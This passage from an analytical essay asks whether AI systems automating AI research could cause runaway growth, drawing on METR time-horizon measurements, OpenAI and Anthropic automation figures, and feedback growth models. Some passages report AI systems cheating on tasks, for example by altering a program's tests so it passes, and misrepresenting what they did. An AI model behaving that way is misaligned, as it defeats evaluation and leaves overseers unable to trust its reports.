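A further difficulty is that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, as Chan and colleagues point out. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the world", in which tens of thousands of people voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to argue that smarter models would add even more than their own figures imply. It is also a reason to expect less from millions of copies of a model slightly worse than the best human researchers.

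Researchers who work at the same time also duplicate one another's efforts, which weakens the argument but does not defeat it. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by assuming that a hundred times as many researchers would make research only about 30 times faster. By the same rule, ten times as much labour would make research 5.6 times faster, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

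### Does the growth continue?

The trends that bring AI labour up to the human level might stop there. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to grow about 10,000-fold more before they reach limits such as electricity shortages, probably well within a decade. Their conservative case therefore assumes that training runs stop growing just as AI reaches parity, and that AI does not accelerate its own development. Algorithms still improve 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running models doubles, so AI labour grows fivefold a year. Total research labour would triple in the first year after parity. In their aggressive case, AI labour continues to grow 25-fold a year.

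They also say that total research labour would grow far more rapidly than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. This is correct, but a hundredth of 2,400 per cent is 24 per cent a year, a rate at which labour takes more than three years to double and grows less than ninefold in a decade. They calculate that ten times faster technological progress over a decade would require a 600-fold increase. A hundredfold slowdown would therefore leave unusually fast growth but nothing like a singularity.

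A shortage of training data could be a more serious obstacle, because it might start to limit progress when AI is near the human level. AI systems have learned largely from what people have written and demonstrated. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, and that people may struggle to demonstrate skills they don't have. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. Biology is less suited to this method because a test may require a slow and expensive experiment. AI research is closer to programming, since a system can change training code and measure whether the change helped.

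Even if AI systems became as good as a competent researcher and then stopped improving, cheaper models and more chips could still increase their numbers. This gives the gap-closing argument an advantage over Good's, which depends on each generation of machines being more intelligent than the last.

### Why should human level matter?

Walsh doubts that reaching the human level of intelligence is special. Intelligence runs along a spectrum from cockroach through mouse to human, and people themselves vary, so he asks whether an explosion would begin when machines passed the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. He expects AI to show that our intelligence is not special, much as Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around us and Darwin showed that we differ little from the apes. Walsh expected in 2016 that machines would surpass us in 30 or 40 years, but he sees no reason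 to think this would set off runaway growth.

He considers the reply that humans are special because only we can design new intelligence, but says it assumes what it is supposed to prove. We may not be intelligent enough to design a machine that could start an intelligence explosion, and even a superhuman machine might not be.

The gap-closing argument is a better reply because it doesn't depend on any special property of human intelligence. The human level matters because humans currently do the research. Once a machine can do a researcher's job, the supply of researchers depends on chips and electricity instead of births and universities. Similarly, the strength of a horse mattered for tractors because horses pulled the ploughs. Once a tractor could pull as much as a team of horses, farmers could plough more land without breeding and feeding more horses.

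This also answers Walsh's question about which humans count. Machines have to match the people who do AI research, at a price that companies can afford, but they don't have to match people at other work, such as plumbing or nursing. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* says, "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research."

Machines will reach parity in this sense gradually, because research includes many kinds of work and they will match people at some of them years before others. Replacing people would remove the limit on the number of researchers, but part of Walsh's objection would still apply, because the machine researchers might also find better machines too hard to design.

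### Which gaps have closed?

Tests of AI systems provide some evidence of how close they are to parity, though the results are very uneven.

| Kind of work | How AI systems compare with people |
|---|---|
| Doctoral-level science questions (GPQA) | Little better than guessing in 2023, better than experts about 18 months later |
| Programming contests (Codeforces) | By early 2025, only about 200 active users had a higher rating than the best AI system |
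| AI research tasks with a time limit (RE-Bench) | By early 2025, level with experts on attempts of up to about four hours |
| AI research tasks in general | Tasks that take an expert seconds in 2023, and hours to days in 2026 |
| Debugging problems from OpenAI's own research | In 2026, GPT-6 still fails some that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days |

The top row shows that machines and people may be evenly matched only briefly. Guessing would score 25 per cent on GPQA, and experts score about 70. AI systems crossed that range in a year and a half, much as Sandberg's model of a linear takeover would predict. The test has flaws. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, its 61 question-writers were experts hired through a freelancing website, and as few as 74 per cent of the questions may have uncontroversially correct answers. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may partly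 reflect agreement with the question-writers.

The same AI system can be better than experts at one part of research and unreliable at another, a combination that would be very strange in a human colleague. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and that in some situations they predict more accurately which research ideas will work. An automated system has also written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, although workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. Yet AI systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done.

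Most tests leave out much of what makes research difficult. Even demanding ones such as RE-Bench set a self-contained, well-defined problem and give quick feedback. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, real researchers choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. People in the laboratory where AI had taken over the coding were left with similar tasks, and these determine whether additional AI labour adds much to progress. Problems that are easy to mark are also easier to train on, so test scores probably make AI systems look closer to parity than they are.

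Success on a project lasting several months would be much stronger evidence of parity than any exam result, because such a project requires many decisions about what to try next and when to give up. Chan and colleagues note that the length of task AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and that if this continued, the systems could handle projects of that length by mid-2028. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) reluctantly put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent.

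## How far are AI systems from doing research without people?

Today's AI systems do much better research with human help than without it. A person usually chooses the problem, notices when the work has gone wrong and corrects it. The autonomy gap is the difference between what a system achieves with this help and what it achieves without it.

The case for a singularity through the removal of people from the loop depends on this gap closing:

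1. As long as AI systems need people to direct and correct them, people limit the pace of research.
2. The amount of work that AI systems can do without help is growing quickly.
3. It will keep growing until it covers whole research projects, from choosing the question to judging the answer.
4. So people will eventually stop limiting the pace of research.

Step 1 is easy to accept, since a person who takes a day to check each result soon becomes the slowest part of a fast machine's research. The evidence for step 2 comes from standard tests and from AI companies' records of their own work. AI systems look much more independent in the tests than in the records.

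### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known tests come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It reports each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR began with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR uses estimates when it has no reliable timings.

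The AI system then attempts every task six times. Its success rate usually falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a smooth curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the system will succeed half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

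A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so the figure doesn't show how long a system can work alone, though people often read it that way. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When GPT-5 had a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

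A system cannot lengthen its time horizon by doing many short tasks. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a complex program where each fix reveals a new problem.

### From seconds to a working week

Lee (2026) lists the first five horizons below in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview. Faisal (2026) gives the figure for GPT-6 Astra in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information. The dates for the last two systems are when their figures appeared.

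| AI system | Date | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months in the latest data, or a tenfold increase every year. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). As of November 2026, these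 figures showed no slowdown.

The individual measurements are much less certain than the table suggests. David Rein of METR warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower, which equals about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

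Part of the trouble was that METR was running out of tasks that AI systems couldn't do, and it needs plenty of them to find the task length at which a system fails half the time. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new tasks raise the limit on what METR can measure, but their lengths are estimates.

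Cheating also makes the results harder to interpret. A system might, for example, change a program's tests so that the program passes. Suppose a system attempts ten long tasks, completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 70 per cent if cheating counts as success, 40 per cent if it counts as failure, and 57 per cent if the evaluators exclude those attempts. Because one of these figures is below 50 per cent and the others are above it, the choice could change the measured horizon a lot. METR's reviewers look for cheating and change the scores where they find it. In June 2026, METR obtained three different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider the figures robust.

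### What happens in real research

OpenAI tracks how its researchers use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running programs and using other tools. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

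The same report found that researchers had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that were estimated to take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier made these time estimates and judged whether the agent had succeeded and whether a researcher had intervened.

Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time, according to the futurist Ramez Naam. He puts their 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80 per cent of the time, at about 15 minutes over the first seven months of the year. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was three hours, or 12 times as long.

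The two figures describe different AI systems and different tasks, as Naam acknowledges. The tasks probably explain at least part of the difference. Researchers at a company may give vague instructions, change their minds or forget to mention something that everyone on the team knows. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when evaluators consider the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. For example, code that passes every test can still be too confusing for anyone else to use.

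METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. The people METR pays have never seen the task before, so they resemble new employees or freelancers. A repair that takes a newcomer two hours might take the engineer who wrote the program 20 minutes. If OpenAI's classifier was estimating the time an experienced colleague would need, its estimate for the same job would be much shorter than METR's.

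OpenAI published newer figures in November in its second *Research acceleration* report (2026). Between March and October, agents' success rate without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months, at least for success rates in this range.

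In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws a less optimistic conclusion from OpenAI's data. He finds that the 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart had implied. Both observations can be correct, because agents can get much better at tasks they usually fail without becoming much more dependable at tasks they usually complete. A company that wants to stop supervising its agents needs them to become more dependable.

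### Anthropic's scale

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the work of AI research and development is done by AI, rather than how long AI can work unaided. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that has divided this work into more than sixty tasks. Raj's *AI is now building AI* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describe the levels of this scale that matter most here.

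| Level | What the AI system does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, "collaborates" | Large chunks of the work, under close human direction | Over 90% at this level or above |
| 4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction, while a person supervises | 26% |
| 5, fully autonomous | Everything from identifying the problem to deploying the solution | None |

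The share at the "leads" level had been below 1 per cent in February, which makes this a remarkable change in six months. The word "leads" may be misleading, though, because a person still supervises, and the index doesn't show how often that person has to step in. It also relies on Anthropic's own reading of its internal records, such as Slack messages.

The zero at level 5 is also ambiguous, because a company might forbid an AI system to deploy anything without permission, however capable it is. The zero shows that Anthropic has not completely handed over any of the measured work, but it doesn't show how much of that work Claude could do alone.

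So far, outsiders have been able to run only small checks on these claims. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI systems on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

METR has had much more access to Anthropic's internal evidence. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that most informed METR's conclusions, so the public can't see it.

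### Small errors in long projects

A success rate of 86 per cent on short tasks sounds respectable until one considers how many short tasks a research project contains. Suppose that a project has 40 steps, that a system gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The chance that all 40 steps succeed is

0.95^40 ≈ 0.13

or 13 per cent. To succeed 80 per cent of the time, the system would have to get about 99.4 per cent of the steps right. Longer projects are even less forgiving.

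| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 82% |

The table can also support optimism. Raising the success rate on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent turns a 200-step project from a probable failure into a probable success. Horizons can therefore grow very quickly while the success rate per step rises only slowly.

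The early evidence fitted this picture fairly well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. But a mistake doesn't have to ruin a long project. People make mistakes constantly and still finish, because they notice and fix most of them.

Suppose the system still makes a mistake on 5 per cent of its steps, but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes. Only 0.5 per cent of its steps now leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 40 steps rises from 13 to 82 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives some evidence that this happens. According to the paper, longer horizons seem to come mainly from greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

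This is a strong reply when mistakes are easy to see. A program that crashes produces an error message, so an agent can keep trying until the program runs. But a badly designed experiment may run perfectly and give a misleading answer, which the agent could build on for weeks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes a version of this problem at OpenAI, where work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

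There is also reason to doubt that random slips are the main problem. If a system had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 50 per cent horizon would be about three times its 80 per cent horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 50 per cent horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80 per cent horizon was three hours, a ratio of more than five. GPT-5 failed the same third of tasks on every attempt, which also suggests that success varies more between tasks than between attempts at the same task. More careful checking might help a system that slips at random, but it would help less if the system lacks an ability the task requires.

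### Is autonomy a single quantity?

If the horizon kept growing smoothly, it would be easy to calculate when it would cover a research project that would take one person six months, or about 1,000 working hours. The calculation could start from METR's latest figure, a horizon of about 40 hours, or from OpenAI's data. If agents complete 46 per cent of OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours, their 50 per cent horizon is probably around two hours.

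| Starting point in late 2026 | If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, from METR's tests | Spring 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 2 hours, from OpenAI's research | Mid-2029 | End of 2031 |

These dates are for a 50 per cent success rate, and more reliable systems would arrive later. But a twentyfold disagreement about what AI systems can do now makes the date only 15 months later at the faster rate. Naam's comparison is therefore a better argument against a forecast for 2027 or 2028 than against the whole idea, unless he is also right that real-world progress is much slower.

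Extrapolating from one-week tasks to six-month projects assumes that the projects are just longer versions of the tasks. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that we have no scale for AI capability on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Hours of human work don't provide such a scale, because they measure how long people take to do the tasks. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require a bit more persistence, while going from one-week tasks to six-month projects may require the ability to tell that an idea has failed.

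Time horizons already differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found roughly exponential trends in other areas too, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but the horizons themselves differed. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

The same unevenness appears within AI research. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded without help at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If a project needs all three, the agent's weakest skill limits how long it can work without help.

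Judgement may be AI systems' weakest research skill. METR's November update included tasks that require more of it. In one, AI systems had to design new evaluations for METR, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A plausible explanation is that such work is slow to mark and therefore hard to train on.

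Anthropic has found a similar contrast. In one of its regular tests, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. The goal is fixed and the speed of each attempt can be measured, so Claude can try one change after another and keep what works.

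Claude has also done well in a more open-ended project with a clear score. Anthropic asked whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100 per cent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

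Anthropic tested Claude's judgement more directly by using moments in real research sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. This copy judged Claude's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

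But Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher did badly. When it repeated the test at moments where the researcher's next step was strong, the AI suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If both results apply to the same system, Claude would beat the researcher overall only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. The test therefore shows that Claude's judgement is improving, but that it could still be considerably worse than a good researcher's.

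Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. It adds that most progress in AI comes from trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas on the scale of the transformer (the neural network design behind today's language models) arrive years apart. This is a fair point about the work between breakthroughs, but even routine research involves choosing which of a hundred possible experiments to run with scarce computing power. We can learn little from current tests about how quickly AI systems are getting better at such choices.

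A horizon of 1,000 hours may not be necessary. People manage long projects by dividing them into short tasks, and a group of agents could do the same. But someone has to judge how to divide the work and change the plan when results are disappointing. In OpenAI's data for August 2026, high-level planning still made up a very small fraction of what agents wrote.

### Does the gap have to close completely?

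An AI system that often fails can still save a researcher time. Suppose a task takes a researcher six hours. An agent attempts it first, and the researcher spends an hour checking the result. If the agent failed, the researcher does the whole task by hand.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 hours | Slightly slower |
| 35% | 4.9 hours | 1.2 times |
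| 80% | 2.2 hours | 2.7 times |
| 95% | 1.3 hours | 4.6 times |
| 100% | 1 hour | 6 times |

The 35 per cent in the table is the success rate that OpenAI reported for tasks of four to eight hours. Even at that rate, the agent saves the researcher time, and a small correction halfway through could turn some of the failures into successes. The saving depends on how long checking takes, and hidden mistakes make it take longer. If checking took three hours instead of one, an agent that succeeded 35 per cent of the time would slow the researcher down.

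Research can speed up before AI systems are able to do it without people. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Anthropic now argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people who spend most of their time setting directions can steer far more work than before. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

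But the table also shows that the speedup has a limit of six times. Once the agent always succeeds, no further improvement in it can make the researcher faster while checking still takes an hour. This is Amdahl's law again, with the researcher as the slow step. Anthropic has had the same problem with code, because Claude writes so much that human review has become a bottleneck.

To get past the limit, a company has to check less, which requires much more reliable agents than saving time does. An agent that fails one time in five can still save a researcher time if someone checks its results. If nobody checks, one wrong result in a hundred may be too many, because later experiments will build on it and the agents running them may not notice. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones. If mistakes occurred at a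 constant rate, a system with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would have a 99 per cent horizon of about 35 minutes.

A company could also use AI systems to check other AI systems. Anthropic estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People had missed all of those bugs, so the automated reviewer is useful alongside human review, but it would be a poor replacement. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the system it reviews, particularly if both are copies of the same model.

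## What kind of feedback would produce runaway growth?

If AI systems closed the autonomy gap and took over AI research completely, each improvement would help produce the next. Progress could still slow down, because the next improvement might be much harder to find. The outcome depends on how strongly past progress affects the speed of further progress, and one simple equation shows the main possibilities.

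### The growth equation

Let A stand for the capability of AI systems on some scale, and let dA/dt be the speed at which it rises. A basic model of feedback is

dA/dt = k · A^p

where k sets the overall pace and p is the strength of the feedback. If p is 0, capability has no effect on the speed of progress. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so A grows by the same percentage every year. If p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, and the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

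The table shows what happens when A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| p | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 5 years | After 9 years | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.9 | 6 | 10 | Linear |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 12 | 30 | Faster than linear, slower than exponential |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 148 | 8,103 | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 1,024 | 10 billion | Singular, infinite after 10 years |
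| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | | | Singular, infinite after 2 years |

When p is above 1, A becomes infinite at the time

t* = 1 / (k · (p − 1) · A₀^(p−1))

where A₀ is the starting level. With k and A₀ both equal to 1, this gives ten years for p = 1.1 and two years for p = 1.5.

Growth becomes infinite in a finite time if each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. At p = 1.5, the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 71 per cent as long as the one before. Times that shrink by a constant proportion have a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Doubling times also shrink this way in Solomonoff's model of computers designing faster computers. At p = 1.1, each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last, and the sum is still finite.

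A small difference in p is hard to notice at first. After one year, A is 2.7 if p is 1 and 2.9 if p is 1.1, but after nine years, A is more than a million times larger if p is 1.1 than if p is 1. Ord warns that our measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy, so if p were close to 1, it would be extremely hard to tell what would happen next.

### Where the exponent comes from

To find out whether p is above 1, we need a theory of how research produces progress. Most recent work on AI uses one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

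dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The other two symbols represent factors that hold research back.

- **λ** measures how much progress suffers from duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that a hundred times as many researchers would work about 30 times as fast corresponds to a λ of about 0.75.
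- **β** measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times as advanced, the same researchers improve it at half the percentage rate.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady exponential growth of technology to exponential population growth.

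AI changes the model because better AI supplies more researchers. Suppose that AI systems do all the research as well as people could, and let A now be their efficiency, the amount of research they do with each unit of computing power. If C is the computing power available, then L = C · A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Each gain in efficiency enlarges the AI workforce, which speeds up research by an amount that depends on λ. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows research down by an amount that depends on β.

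For example, if λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, p is 1.25 and each doubling of efficiency takes 16 per cent less time than the last. If β is 1 instead, p is 0.75 and each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last.

More chips make k larger and the infinity arrive sooner, but a one-off increase can't produce an infinity if λ is below β. Similarly, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of this feedback, shows that permanently assigning half of the AI researchers to other work, such as safety, would only postpone the infinity. To turn singular growth into exponential growth, a company would have to keep raising the share of researchers doing other work. With the paper's illustrative values, that share would have to reach 47 per cent once AI was ten times as capable as at the start, and 85 per cent once it was a thousand times as capable.

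### Returns to research

Many authors express the threshold using a single number, the returns to research, r = λ/β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defines r in its appendix as the number of times AI software doubles in capacity when the cumulative work on it doubles. If r is above 1, λ is greater than β, so this is the same threshold as before.

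In their toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. The pace of growth after that depends on how many papers each further doubling requires.

| Papers needed for each doubling | AI researchers at work | Months for each doubling | Approximate r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 | Infinite after 8 months |
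| 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.6 | Progress slows down |

Research gets harder in all three cases. Progress still accelerates in the top row because the number of papers needed rises by half each time while the number of researchers doubles.

Solving Jones's equation shows why r equals λ/β. In the solution given by Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, A^β is proportional to the total of all past research, adjusted for duplication. If research effort is growing steadily, each doubling of cumulative research therefore produces λ doublings of A^β, and so λ/β doublings of A.

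Ord uses the letter r for the exponent called p here, which can be confused with r = λ/β. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, p is 1.25 but λ/β is 1.5. The two numbers are always on the same side of 1, since p − 1 = β · (λ/β − 1), but someone who used a published value of r = λ/β as the exponent in the growth equation would usually get the wrong date.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the growth equation, anything faster than exponential growth becomes infinite. In August 2026 Ord showed that this is a consequence of making the speed of progress depend on a fixed power of A. He considered a different equation,

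dA/dt = A · log(A)

in which the percentage growth rate is log(A). That rate rises without bound, so growth is super-exponential. But it rises too slowly for A ever to become infinite. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. After ten years it is a number with 6,631 digits, which is absurdly large but finite.

The doubling times again explain the difference. In this equation, the tenth doubling takes about a tenth of a year and the hundredth takes about a hundredth of a year. The doublings keep getting shorter, but the sum 1/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 + ... grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long.

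A general test works for any equation in which the speed of progress is some function f(A). Each small step upwards takes a time equal to its size divided by the speed, so the time needed to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, growth is singular. If not, A stays finite for ever.

Ord suggests that AI research could follow his equation if researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of their number. Total progress would then be proportional to A · log(A), a form Kurzweil had preferred for a similar reason. But Ord admits that only a narrow range of equations behaves like this, and that duplicated effort or rising difficulty could easily push growth out of that range. He thinks a different feature of AI research is much more important.

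### Feedback in steps

If a microphone is held near the loudspeaker it is connected to, the sound loops between them and gets louder. At a distance of 30 metres, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps are short enough that an equation for continuous growth describes the rise well enough.

Jones's equation assumes that every discovery immediately improves the whole AI workforce, but developers may need months to train a new model before it can do any research.

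This makes an enormous difference when feedback is strong. Take the growth equation with p = 2, k = 1 and A starting at 1, which gives an infinity after one year. Now suppose that AI systems can only use their improvements at the end of each year. A then goes

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442

and so on. At the moment when the continuous version becomes infinite, the stepwise version has reached 2. It later grows at an astonishing rate, but it never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite steps always has a finite total. Making the steps bigger can't change that.

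Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many steps in a finite time. This brings in the generation time, which is how long one full turn of the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to the successor it helped to build. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth turn and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Ord's theorem is that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

Σ Tₙ is finite and Σ ΔAₙ is infinite

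where Σ means the sum over all turns. In words, the turns must get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a limited time, and the improvements must add up to more than any limit. The proof is short. If the times have no finite sum, only finitely many turns can happen before any given date. If the improvements have a finite sum, A never rises above it. If both conditions hold, A passes every finite level before the times run out.

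For example, suppose the first turn takes 12 months, each later turn takes half as long as the one before, and every turn doubles A. The total time is 24 months. The table compares this loop with one that is identical except that no turn can take less than a month.

| Turn | A afterwards | Length with no minimum | Total time | Length with a one-month minimum | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
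| 1 | 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 | 6 months | 18 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 8 | 3 months | 21 months | 3 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 16 | 1.5 months | 22.5 months | 1.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 5 | 32 | 3 weeks | 23.3 months | 1 month | 23.5 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours | just under 24 months | 1 month | 28.5 months |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 minute | just under 24 months | 1 month | 38.5 months |

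The minimum removes the infinity completely. It has little effect until the fifth turn, and afterwards A still doubles every month.

### When the "infinite" process is the slow one

Neither condition in the theorem can make up for a failure of the other, as Ord illustrates with two extreme cases. In one, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, but A never becomes infinite because the times have no finite sum. In the other, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years, only slightly less, and adds just 1/n to A, yet A eventually becomes infinite because the times do have a finite sum.

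Whether a process ever becomes infinite can matter little in practice, and anyone living through one of these two cases should worry much more about the one that never does. If A starts at 1, that process reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after two years and one month it reaches a number with 620 digits. The process with a singularity becomes infinite after about 101 years, but after 90 years it has only reached about 226.

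Li and colleagues found something similar when they added a delay to Jones's equation. In their version, a discovery immediately makes further ideas harder to find but takes a fixed time to improve the AI workforce. A delay of any length prevents A from becoming infinite. But if r is above 1, growth remains super-exponential, and in the long run the logarithm of A is multiplied by r over each period as long as the delay.

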